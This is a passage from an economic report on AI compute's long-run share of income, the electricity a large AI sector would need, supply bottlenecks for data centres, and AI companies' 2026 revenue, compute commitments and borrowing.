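Restrepo assumes that compute grows and does not model why anyone would pay for it. In the cabin example, a unit of compute earns a fifth of a cabin each week. If the chips, buildings and power for each unit cost a quarter of a cabin a week, companies would stop adding compute, and its share of income would stop rising. Thompson and colleagues warn that the real economy could settle at a point where AI can do all work but is too expensive to use for much of it.

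They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Roodman and Bye found that AI models have been getting cheaper much faster than that, but their estimate covers only the cost of running a model. A company that automates a task may also have to buy cameras, adapt the system and reorganise its work.

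Slower hardware progress would make additional compute more expensive. Thompson and colleagues show that yearly gains in the performance of general-purpose processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They argue that AI chips face the same physical limits, although they have kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can compensate for a while. Between 2014 and 2023, they had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, while more efficient hardware had the effect of a 45-fold increase. If both hardware and algorithms stopped improving, doubling the amount of compute would roughly double its cost.

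Growth in AI compute has not slowed in this way so far. AI chips are still becoming more efficient, and Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026 as in the previous quarter. Even a slowdown would only postpone Restrepo's result, unless compute stopped growing.

Thompson and colleagues also doubted that more compute would quickly give AI every human ability. In August 2025, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was 16%, while people averaged 62%. By then, the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold. This example is out of date because the best models passed the human average in early 2026, but a high score on a puzzle test still does not show that AI can do all physical and social work.

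### When physical production is the limit

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about AI's share. They divide the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which needs a person or machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both require a lot of thought. The two kinds of work are complements. For example, a better recipe helps a cook, but the cook still needs a kitchen and ingredients to make a meal.

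In their model,

output = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where P is physical production, I is intelligence production and τ sets the importance of the physical part. The elasticity of substitution between them, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). Kording and Marinescu set it at 0.6, so ρ is about −0.67. If each input earns the value of what it adds, the ratio of intelligence income to physical income is proportional to (I/P)^ρ. A thousandfold rise in intelligence therefore cuts the ratio by a factor of 100.

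Suppose each part starts with half of all income. The table shows what happens when intelligence grows and physical production stays fixed.

| Growth in intelligence production | Total output | Intelligence's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 18% |
| 1,000-fold | 2.8 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.83 | 0% |

The income goes instead to physical workers and the owners of physical equipment. AI gradually pushes people out of intelligence work, and in Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation their wages first rise and then fall. Once AI does all intelligence work, adding more AI raises wages again, but only up to a ceiling.

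These results depend on an elasticity that nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu took their value of 0.6 from studies of how easily US manufacturers substitute equipment for workers. With an elasticity above one, intelligence's share would rise towards 100%. That could happen if virtual services replaced many physical ones.

The results also depend on how quickly physical production grows. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or roughly 5% a year, far more slowly than the price of AI. But AI-controlled machines might eventually build more machines and keep physical production growing. Restrepo's bundle would then receive nearly all income, as the theorem predicts. If machines remained much scarcer than computing, most of that income would go to the owners of machines and only a little to data centres. Both models can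 therefore be right, because "compute" covers more in Restrepo's model than in the other.

### Scenarios with and without full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model both full automation and the years leading up to it. They rank tasks by the compute needed to automate them, and assume that machines can do steadily more complex tasks over time. Labour starts with 66% of income, and how that share changes depends on how many very complex tasks there are and whether investment keeps up with automation.

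In the business-as-usual scenario, 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year and some always remain. Output grows by about 2% a year, and labour's share falls slightly. In two AGI scenarios, machines can do every task after 20 years in one and after five in the other. Wages collapse before that point, and output growth eventually reaches 18% a year. In the last scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once companies have built enough equipment to make human work scarce again.

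After full automation, Korinek and Suh's production function adds inputs together in the same way as Restrepo's, but with capital in place of compute. At their starting level of 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, workers would receive 18% of income. If capital then grew 18% a year for twenty years, workers' share would fall below 1%. But their measure of capital includes factories, power stations and robots as well as computers. Korinek and Suh expect compute to earn unusually high returns while it is scarce, and then the same return as other capital. Its long-run share of income would then depend on how much of the world's capital consists of computers.

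Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) examines the share of world output invested in compute, rather than compute's share of income. It models a world economy in which spending on chips and research lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more spending. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise people's consumption over time. Epoch AI found that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world GDP.

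With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 24% of world output to AI, or $25 trillion in 2025, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). The amount is so large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could take over much of their work. The share falls to about 15% if investors think AI may never automate more than 30% of tasks, and if developers capture only part of the benefits of their research.

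Actual capital spending on AI is about 1% of gross world product. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may see flaws in the model. Those flaws probably explain more of the gap than underinvestment does. Epoch AI calls the 20% result unrealistic and attributes such results partly to the assumption that AI can replace all labour without robots or other equipment. It presents GATE's results as consequences of the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

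GATE has no prices or wages, so it doesn't directly give compute's share of income. But the *GATE* (2025) technical paper gives the production function:

output = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ,

where A is a constant, T is work by people and AI, K is other capital and F is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. If markets were competitive, each exponent would be that input's share of income. With invented values of 0.30 for α and 0.05 for μ, people and AI would together receive 65%. Compute could receive almost all of that 65% after full automation, but no more.

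| Model | Main assumption | Long-run share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | AI can do all work, and compute grows without limit | Compute, including energy and machines: tends to 100% |
| Kording and Marinescu, baseline | AI grows, physical production does not | Intelligence work: tends to 0% (calculated) |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Some tasks always remain for people | All capital: rises slightly from about a third |
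| Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | Full automation in 5 or 20 years | All capital: tends to 100% |
| GATE | Other capital and land keep fixed shares | Compute: at most 65% with the invented exponents |

### Who would be paid if something else were scarce

In Restrepo's model, output has constant returns to labour and compute alone. Thompson and colleagues object that rare earth minerals or other materials could limit growth even if AI could do all human work. Restrepo's result would hold only if AI could also replace materials, space and energy.

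If land is scarce, landowners could receive most of the income instead. Suppose each cabin needs a plot, only 500 plots become available each week, and providing a unit of compute costs 0.05 cabins a week. Companies add compute until they have 2,100 units, enough to use every plot. Competition then pushes the price of compute down to its cost. Compute receives 105 cabins a week, workers receive 20, and landowners receive 375, or 75% of the total. Each worker earns a fifth of a cabin a week, less than before AI, because the compute that could replace a worker has become cheap.

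Restrepo accepts that the guarantee about wages fails in such a case, but notes that wages and land income together would still rise, from 50 cabins to 395 in the example. This increase helps workers only if they own land or receive part of the income from it. Restrepo also expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

Korinek and Suh find a similar effect when they add a fixed resource that always receives 10% of income, which leaves at most 90% for capital. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years, and growth eventually stops. The resource's share stays at 10% only because of the type of equation they use. If other inputs were poor substitutes for the resource, its share would rise as they became more plentiful.

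Energy differs from land because companies can build more power stations. Until they do, owners of existing stations can charge much more for electricity. The chip from earlier rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.4 kilowatt-hours in that time, at 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips were plentiful and cost $1 an hour to own, operators short of power would pay up to 71 cents per kilowatt-hour. Power companies would then receive about half of the rental income, instead of 6%.

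If chip-making were the bottleneck, the gains would go to chip manufacturers, their equipment suppliers and anyone who already owned chips. Korinek and Suh expect these gains to be temporary because companies can build more chip factories, but the adjustment could take a long time. While compute is very scarce, it earns as much as the workers it could replace. Its return falls as companies add more, until it matches the return on other equipment.

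Which factor is scarce also matters for policy. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income from the gains, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. If land or minerals were scarce instead, public ownership of chips would bring in little money, and governments would have to tax or own the land or minerals.

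## How much electricity a large share of output would need

AI uses about four times as much electricity per dollar of output as the overall US economy. At that rate, an AI sector producing a quarter of US GDP would need almost as much electricity as the country now generates. If AI produced ten times as much value per kilowatt-hour, the same share of GDP would take a tenth as much electricity.

### Electricity per dollar of AI output

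Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US AI computing used $11.9 billion of electricity in 2025 and produced AI GDP of $250.7 billion. They price the electricity at industrial rates, which were 8.11 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in October 2024 and 8.65 cents a year later, according to YCharts' *US Electric Utility Industrial Retail Price* (2025). At 8.5 cents, $11.9 billion buys 140 TWh, so

electricity per dollar of AI GDP = 140 billion kWh ÷ $250.7 billion = 0.56 kWh.

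The United States generated 4,430 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again*. That is 0.14 kWh per dollar of its $30.8 trillion GDP. The world average is higher, at about 0.25 kWh per dollar if gross world product is around $115 trillion.

An error in the estimate of AI's electricity use would barely change the figure of 0.56 kWh per dollar, because Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP would change in proportion. It depends more on chip rents and how much AI companies charge above the cost of computing. If the whole industry earned 1.8 times its computing costs, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, AI would use about 0.35 kWh per dollar.

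### From a share of output to a share of electricity

Let s be AI's share of output, e its share of electricity, and r the electricity AI uses per dollar divided by what the rest of the economy uses per dollar. Then

e/(1 − e) = r × s/(1 − s).

In the United States, r is about 4. AI output worth a quarter of the country's 2025 GDP, or $7.7 trillion, would take 4,300 TWh at 0.56 kWh per dollar. AI would then use 57% of the country's electricity, because the other three quarters of the economy would still need power.

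That calculation assumes AI output replaces other output and total GDP stays the same, in which case generation would have to rise by 70%. If AI output were added to existing output instead, generation would have to rise to 2.25 times its current level, though AI's share would still be 57%. US generation grew by 2.8% in 2025, and at that rate the larger increase would take 29 years. In August 2026, generation was 6.8% higher than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (2026). At that rate, it would take 12 years, although the weather can distort a single month's figure.

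The table shows AI's share of US electricity if each kilowatt-hour it uses becomes more valuable while the rest of the economy stays as it is.

| AI's share of US GDP | 2025 value per kWh | Twice the value | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 26% | 15% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 57% | 40% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 80% | 66% | 28% | 4% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 78% | 26% |

If each kilowatt-hour yielded ten times as much value, output worth a quarter of 2025 GDP would require 430 TWh, less than double what all US data centres used that year.

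### What would make a kilowatt-hour worth more

When chips become more efficient, each kilowatt-hour does more computing, but the price of computing also falls, so the value of a kilowatt-hour may not rise. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that, if the electricity price stayed constant, AI chips did 55% more computing per kilowatt-hour in 2025 than in 2024, while spending per unit of computing fell by 23%. AI GDP per kilowatt-hour rose by about 20%. It had fallen by 4% the year before, so the average gain over the two years was 8% a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about 30 years.

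Competition is another reason to doubt that the value per kilowatt-hour could rise a hundredfold. AI GDP of $250.7 billion from 140 TWh is $1.79 per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 billion a year from each gigawatt of continuous use. A hundredfold rise would bring that to $1.6 trillion. Unless the equipment had become enormously expensive, anyone who could build a data centre would do so, and the extra supply would push down the price of computing.

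The same holds in Wachter and Wachter's model, where each dollar of AI equipment eventually produces about $1.20 of output a year, however productive AI becomes. In the long run, value per kilowatt-hour rises only if the equipment costs more per kilowatt, wears out faster, or has to generate more income for others in the business, such as staff and model owners.

Equipment is probably becoming more expensive per kilowatt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites Epoch AI data in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*. The data suggest that the performance per dollar of leading AI chips rose less than tenfold in a decade, or under 26% a year, while performance per watt rose by 30–40% a year. With gains of 26% and 35%, the cost per watt would rise by about 7% a year, close to the 8% average above.

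The rest of the economy is also producing more per kilowatt-hour. In 2025, US GDP grew by about 5% in current dollars and electricity generation by 2.8%, so output per kilowatt-hour rose by about 2%. If AI's output per kilowatt-hour grew by 7% a year until 2050 and the rest of the economy's by 2%, r, the ratio of AI's electricity use per dollar of output to the rest of the economy's, would fall from 4 to about 1.2. If AI then made up a quarter of GDP, it would use just under 30% of US electricity. With the same r, a 10% share of electricity in 2050, as in Kim and colleagues' baseline, would correspond to about 8% of GDP.

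A shortage of computing could temporarily make the value of output per kilowatt-hour rise much faster. Suppose one chip drawing 1.4 kW did the work of one office worker, whose output Wachter and Wachter value at $175,000 a year. The chip would use 12,300 kWh a year, so each kilowatt-hour would produce $14 of output, eight times the 2025 figure. Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million AI workers. At the same power and output per worker, these would need 420 GW, or 3,700 TWh a year, to produce $52 trillion. This is 0.07 kWh per dollar, half the current US average.

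### The gigawatt scenarios

Wachter and Wachter estimate how much power the AI equipment in their three scenarios would need. After 2030, companies own $1.8 trillion of equipment in the moderate scenario, $4.7 trillion with one further boom and $12.8 trillion with two. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the equipment would need 141, 380 and 1,020 GW.

The $12.5 billion is the middle of Amodei's range of $10–15 billion. Wachter and Wachter also cite a calculation by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that puts the cost as high as $40 billion. At that cost, the same equipment would need less than a third as much power. The next table shows the electricity needed at each cost as a share of the world total, assuming that everything else uses 32,700 TWh, roughly its level in 2030 if total consumption grows by 3% a year. The first percentage is for data centres running at full power all year, and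 the second is for data centres averaging half power.

| Scenario | AI's share of output | Power at $12.5 billion per GW | Share of world electricity | Power at $40 billion per GW | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 8% | 141 GW | 3.6% / 1.9% | 44 GW | 1.2% / 0.6% |
| One further boom | 19% | 380 GW | 9.2% / 4.8% | 119 GW | 3.1% / 1.6% |
| Two further booms | 39% | 1,020 GW | 21% / 12% | 319 GW | 7.9% / 4.1% |

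Output is given as a share of the US economy, but electricity is given as a share of the world total because the companies build data centres in many countries. If all 141 GW were in the United States and ran at full power, they would use 22% of US electricity, not far from the 26% in the earlier table for the same output share.

The lower cost per gigawatt gives 0.6 kWh per dollar of AI output at full power, close to the 0.56 kWh from Korinek and McKelvey's figures. The agreement is partly luck, because it depends on Wachter and Wachter's assumption that equipment owners receive a third of AI income. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, computing costs equal 87% of AI GDP. With equipment at $40 billion per gigawatt, Wachter and Wachter's method would give about 0.5 kWh if owners received 87% of AI income and 0.19 kWh if they received a third.

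The higher cost looks more realistic for current equipment. Aschenbrenner prices an H100 at about $25,000, assumes chips are half the cost of a computing cluster, and cites an estimate of 1.4 kW per chip including cooling and networking. Those inputs give $36 billion per gigawatt. For 2026, Epoch AI forecasts about $1 trillion of AI investment, and memory production allows 25 GW of new servers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives $40 billion per gigawatt, but this check is rough because some of the money pays for buildings that will open later.

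The right-hand side of the table is therefore the better guide to how much electricity the equipment would use. It is less reliable for how much the equipment would produce, because that depends on the share of AI income assumed to go to the owners.

Wachter and Wachter also calculate when AI capacity would reach 4,000 GW, a figure based on Elon Musk's ambition to launch 1,000 GW of computing into orbit each year. If a quarter of the equipment wore out annually, total capacity would level off at four times the yearly launches. In their model, capacity grows by an average of 6.8% a year after 2030. It would reach 4,000 GW in 2081 in the moderate scenario, 2065 with one further boom and 2051 with two. Reaching that level within a decade, starting from 380 GW, would require growth of more than 25% a year.

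Running 4,000 GW of AI capacity on the ground at full power would use 35,000 TWh a year, more than the world consumed in 2025. If all other use had reached 47,500 TWh by 2051, AI would use 42% of all electricity, or 27% if it ran at half power. The dates assume that the cost of a gigawatt never changes. If that cost rose by 7% a year, spending that grew by 6.8% a year would add no capacity.

### Claims that AI will take most electricity

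Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave the highest figure at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing in April 2025. He said "many people" think the industry's share will go "from 3 percent to 99 percent of total generation", according to the official record, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025). He gave no date and did not name anyone who had made the forecast.

Schmidt said data centres would most likely need another 29 GW by 2027 and 67 GW more by 2030. If he meant the United States, and other electricity use stayed the same, the extra 96 GW would raise data centres' share of the country's electricity use to about 13% running at half power, or 20% at full power. At the same hearing, David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, cited Berkeley Lab's projection that the share would reach 6.7–12% by 2028.

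*Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (Schmidt, 2025) contains the claim that the future of computation needs "potentially 100x more energy", but not the 99% figure. A hundred times what US data centres used in 2025 is 23,400 TWh, which would be 85% of the country's electricity if other use stayed flat. Reaching 99% would take about 415,000 TWh, nearly 1,800 times what data centres used in 2025 and 94 times everything the country generates. Data-centre use would have to grow 4.5-fold every year to get there by 2030, or by 35% a year to get there by 2050. At the 2025 growth rate of 22%, it would take about 38 years.

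The value of the output is a bigger obstacle than the growth rate. At the 2025 value per kilowatt-hour, AI would have to make up 96% of an economy about 25 times its current size. If AI produced as much as current US GDP, each kilowatt-hour it used would produce 7.4 cents of output, less than industrial customers now pay for a kilowatt-hour. A 99% share of electricity use therefore requires either a many times larger economy or much cheaper electricity.

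Aschenbrenner expected world AI investment to roughly double each year, and compared the power needed with US electricity production.

| Year | World AI investment | Power compared with US electricity production |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 100% |

According to a footnote in Situational Awareness, the last figure uses US electricity production only as a yardstick. Much of the computing would be in other countries, so the figure is not a forecast that AI will use all of America's electricity. US production was 4,250 TWh at the time, which would be about 12% of the world's electricity in 2030. The percentages cover only the power needed by one year's chip shipments, so chips from earlier years would add to them. Aschenbrenner also projected that one training cluster would draw 100 GW by about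 2030, or 876 TWh a year, more than a fifth of US production.

His power figure for 2026, 5% of US electricity production, still looks about right. It equals an average of 24 GW, about the most that memory makers can support this year. But investment is about twice his figure, so each gigawatt costs about twice what he assumed. He kept power at 1 kW per H100 equivalent until 2030, although he expected performance per dollar to improve by about 35% a year. If a gigawatt still cost $40 billion in 2030, investment of $8 trillion would buy 200 GW, equal to about 40% of US production.

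To go from 5% in 2026 to 100% in 2030, the power of each year's new chips would have to rise 2.1-fold every year. That path already looks unlikely by 2028, when it requires about 100 GW of new servers, four times what memory production allows in 2027. At the 2025 value per kilowatt-hour, the chips shipped in 2030 would also have to produce $7.6 trillion a year, about a quarter of current US GDP. Aschenbrenner answers that white-collar workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so automating even a fraction of their work would cover the cost.

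Sam Altman's claims are the vaguest. He made his remark about "a significant fraction of the power on Earth" at an event held by the chip maker AMD, when asked whether there are ever enough GPUs, and added, "And maybe we're going to get there" (Laptop Mag, 2025). The next month he told the comedian Theo Von, on This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025), that he guessed "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time", but immediately said he did not know, because companies might build them in space instead. He also told Von that supplying as much AI as people will want would probably require nuclear fusion. He gave no date on either occasion.

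If "a significant fraction" means a tenth of world electricity, AI could reach it if current trends continue. AI would need about 3,200 TWh a year if other electricity use stayed at today's level. If AI's use grew by 50% a year, as in 2025, it would get there in about eight years. At 25% a year, it would take 15. At the 2025 value per kilowatt-hour, 3,200 TWh would correspond to about $5.7 trillion of AI output, or 5% of gross world product.

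OpenAI's plans are much smaller than that. Its Stargate sites and related projects had nearly 7 GW of planned capacity in September 2025, and it has since added more than 1 GW in Michigan, 3.2 GW in Georgia and about 8 GW in Ohio, according to Fortune (2026). Together, these sites would use about 170 TWh a year at full power, or 0.6% of world electricity consumption in 2025. OpenAI has also urged the United States to add up to 100 GW of generating capacity a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI calls on U.S. to build 100 gigawatts of additional power-generating capacity*, but that capacity would serve all electricity users.

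If a 1 GW data centre takes up four square kilometres, covering 1% of the world's land with data centres would require about 370,000 GW, or 3.3 million TWh a year, more than 110 times what the world consumed in 2025. AI's electricity use could reach that level in 25 years if it kept growing by 50% a year. But if AI then produced as much as the world economy does today, each kilowatt-hour would yield only 3.5 cents of output, less than half the current US industrial electricity price. To match its 2025 value per kilowatt-hour, AI would have to produce about 50 times today's gross world product.

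## What could slow construction

Developers of AI data centres need chips, power, money and permission to build. The supply of memory chips is the tightest limit until at least the end of 2027, and slow grid connections could hold back growth well into the 2030s. These shortages delay construction but don't limit it permanently, because manufacturers and grid companies can expand. Too little revenue or lasting public opposition could limit it permanently.

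### Chips and memory

In 2025, manufacturers could not package enough high-end chips. Packaging, the final stage of production, encloses the silicon and connects it to power. By early 2026, the tighter limit was a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep AI chips running. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

AI systems need far more memory than they used to. The leading systems contained less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023, and by 2027 they will contain more than 1,000. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a factory that switches to it makes less memory in total. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks.

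A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so one approved in 2026 will not add supply until 2028. But BloombergNEF found that manufacturers are already adding more than enough capacity to meet demand, according to Latitude Media. This finding can be consistent with the memory shortage, which concerns the next year or two, because BloombergNEF's forecast runs to 2035.

An interruption to helium supplies could prolong the shortage. Chip factories use helium for cooling and have no substitute for it in making high-performance chips. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf, kept working by drawing on stocks and buying from other suppliers.

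### Transformers, turbines and the grid

Electrical equipment takes longer to get than chips, and grid connections take longer still. The table counts current waiting times forward from the end of 2026. Most of these times come from the IEA's 2026 report, but the one for transmission lines comes from its 2025 report, *Energy and AI*.

| Link in the chain | Current wait or capacity | Available if ordered at the end of 2026 |
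|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | About 2 years for a new factory | About 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year | 2028 or later for extra supply |
| Transformers | 2–3 years on average, up to 5 for high-power ones | 2028–2031 |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | About 2031 |
| Grid connections | 5–10 years in many places | 2031–2036 |
| New transmission lines | 4–8 years in advanced economies | 2030–2034 |

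Chips and memory limit growth for about two years, and the grid limits it for up to ten. Gas turbines and transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, fall in between.

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. American buyers ordered about 54 GW, just over 40% of the world total, which implies worldwide orders of about 130 GW. The leading manufacturers can make only 50–60 GW a year, so the 2025 orders equal more than two years of their output. Data centres were not the main cause, as only about 10% of the American orders were clearly for powering them directly. Another 24 GW, however, went to states where data centres use a lot of electricity or are growing fast. Some buyers also ordered early because they feared even longer waits, so the backlog may overstate how many turbines they need soon.

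A grid connection takes years because the operator must study whether each project would overload the network, and may have to build new lines or substations. James reports that the US grid has never connected more than 7.1 GW of data-centre capacity in one year. BloombergNEF calculates that repeating this record every year would still leave the country 19 GW short in 2035, even after counting onsite gas plants.

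That shortfall is a tenth of the 194 GW that BloombergNEF forecasts for 2035. Connecting 9 GW a year to the grid instead of 7.1 GW would close it. If the rate stayed at 7.1 GW, the missing capacity would be connected less than three years after 2035. But the estimate assumes that developers finish their other projects on time, and James reports that close to half of the US data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation. Mark Daly, a co-author of the BloombergNEF forecast, told Latitude Media that its assumed building rates could be "too generous".

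Data centres can sometimes expand despite a shortage of new power stations. Carter and colleagues find that supply-chain and permitting problems would prevent much new generating capacity from opening by 2030, and that existing gas and coal plants would run more to meet higher demand. They can do so only where they have spare capacity and the grid can carry their output to the data centres.

### Why onsite gas plants need spare turbines

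Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants, but the IEA finds that these plants need 30–70% more capacity than the data centre uses. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes a year without it. A gas turbine is available only 85–95% of the time because it breaks down and needs maintenance.

Suppose a data centre needs 1 GW at all times, and each turbine produces 100 MW and is available 95% of the time. With ten turbines, all would be working only 60% of the time. With 13, the site would be short of power for about 27 hours a year. It would need 16, or 1.6 GW, to reduce this to about three minutes. Smaller turbines need less spare capacity, because each failure removes less power. Twenty-eight 50 MW turbines, or 1.4 GW, would be enough.

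These calculations assume that turbines fail independently. If all the turbines depend on one gas pipeline, an interruption to it stops them all, so the site may also need stored fuel. The power use of AI workloads also changes quickly. One data centre block went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, while a typical fast-starting gas turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output. Operators install batteries to cover such jumps.

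Spare turbines make onsite power expensive. At 85% availability, it costs about 18–22 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana pay as little as 6 cents for grid electricity. In Europe, where gas costs more, onsite power costs 19–30 cents.

In March 2026, data centres worldwide had 2 GW of onsite gas power in operation and 114 GW planned, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Latitude Media reported that BloombergNEF was tracking 124 GW by July, but that builders had started only a small part of it and most projects had not named an equipment supplier. If all the projects used turbines, they would need more than two years of the world's turbine production.

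The IEA expects 15–27 GW of onsite gas capacity to be operating by 2030. After allowing for spare capacity, that would supply 9–20 GW of data-centre demand. The agency doubts that onsite gas is always faster than a grid connection, because a turbine ordered now takes about five years to arrive. Developers who already have turbines on order therefore have a large advantage over those still choosing a site.

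### What one gigawatt has to earn

AI data centres have to earn back their cost quickly because their most expensive parts do not last long. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including computing equipment, at $40–50 billion per gigawatt. This is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power station of the same capacity, and a nuclear station can earn money for decades.

To see how much revenue a gigawatt needs, suppose it costs $40 billion, of which $30 billion pays for computing equipment and $10 billion for the building and its power systems. The equal yearly payment that recovers a cost over n years, with a yearly return r, is

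payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

To earn a 10% return, equipment that lasts five years must bring in $7.9 billion a year, and a building that lasts 15 years must bring in $1.3 billion. Electricity at 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.7 billion if the site runs at full power. The total is about $10 billion a year, before staff and maintenance.

| Life of the computing equipment | Computing equipment | Building | Electricity | Revenue needed per year |
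|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $14.1 billion |
| 5 years | $7.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| 15 years | $3.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion | $6.0 billion |

Goldman Sachs's estimate of required revenue, described earlier, gives a similar result. At $40 billion per gigawatt, its $1.73 trillion of spending would buy 43 GW, and the required revenue of $470 billion a year would be $10.9 billion per gigawatt.

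The owner of the data centre needs the $10 billion. An AI company that rents the computing has to charge its customers more than that, because it also has staff and other costs. If computing took 55% of its revenue, as at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, its customers would have to pay about $18 billion a year for each gigawatt.

### Revenue so far

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times its revenue a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented on costly short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of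 about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter from 144% in the second, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Serving customers is still very profitable, with revenue in the first half of the year more than five times the estimated cost of the computing used to serve them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that this cost was less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the period. Most of the rest went on developing models, so the business depends on future models earning enough to justify their cost.

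OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That was almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But OpenAI's operating loss was larger than its revenue, at more than $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

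The two companies' combined revenue is about $108 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, less than a quarter of the $470 billion that Goldman Sachs thinks data-centre owners need from 2028 to 2030. The two companies need not cover the whole $470 billion, since much of the new computing will serve other customers, such as advertisers and ordinary cloud users. But only part of their revenue goes to data-centre owners, which widens the gap. Their combined revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, so they could close the gap if growth slowed gradually, but not if it stopped soon.

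Anthropic has promised to pay for much more computing than it uses now. Its commitments reached $900.9 billion in November and run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A total of $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. If this includes the first year's payments, the rest averages $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. At that rate, Anthropic would need more than three times its current revenue to keep computing at 55% of revenue.

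Anthropic has committed to pay for computing capacity, but its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic's own obligations are not all firm either. Of the $895.4 billion it reported at the start of November, $213.8 billion depended on suppliers' financing, facilities or approvals, or came from contracts that allow termination, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Amended*. If demand fell short of expectations, some of this capacity would never open.

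### Growing reliance on debt

Large technology companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. In 2026 their capital spending will absorb almost all of that cash, so they are borrowing more. Normally cash-rich AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025, according to the IEA. Wachter and Wachter report that Oracle arranged $50 billion of financing in February 2026. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

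Leases also let technology companies use data centres that others have paid to build. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, but its chip leases run for about five, so someone will have to find new chips or another use for the power when those leases end.

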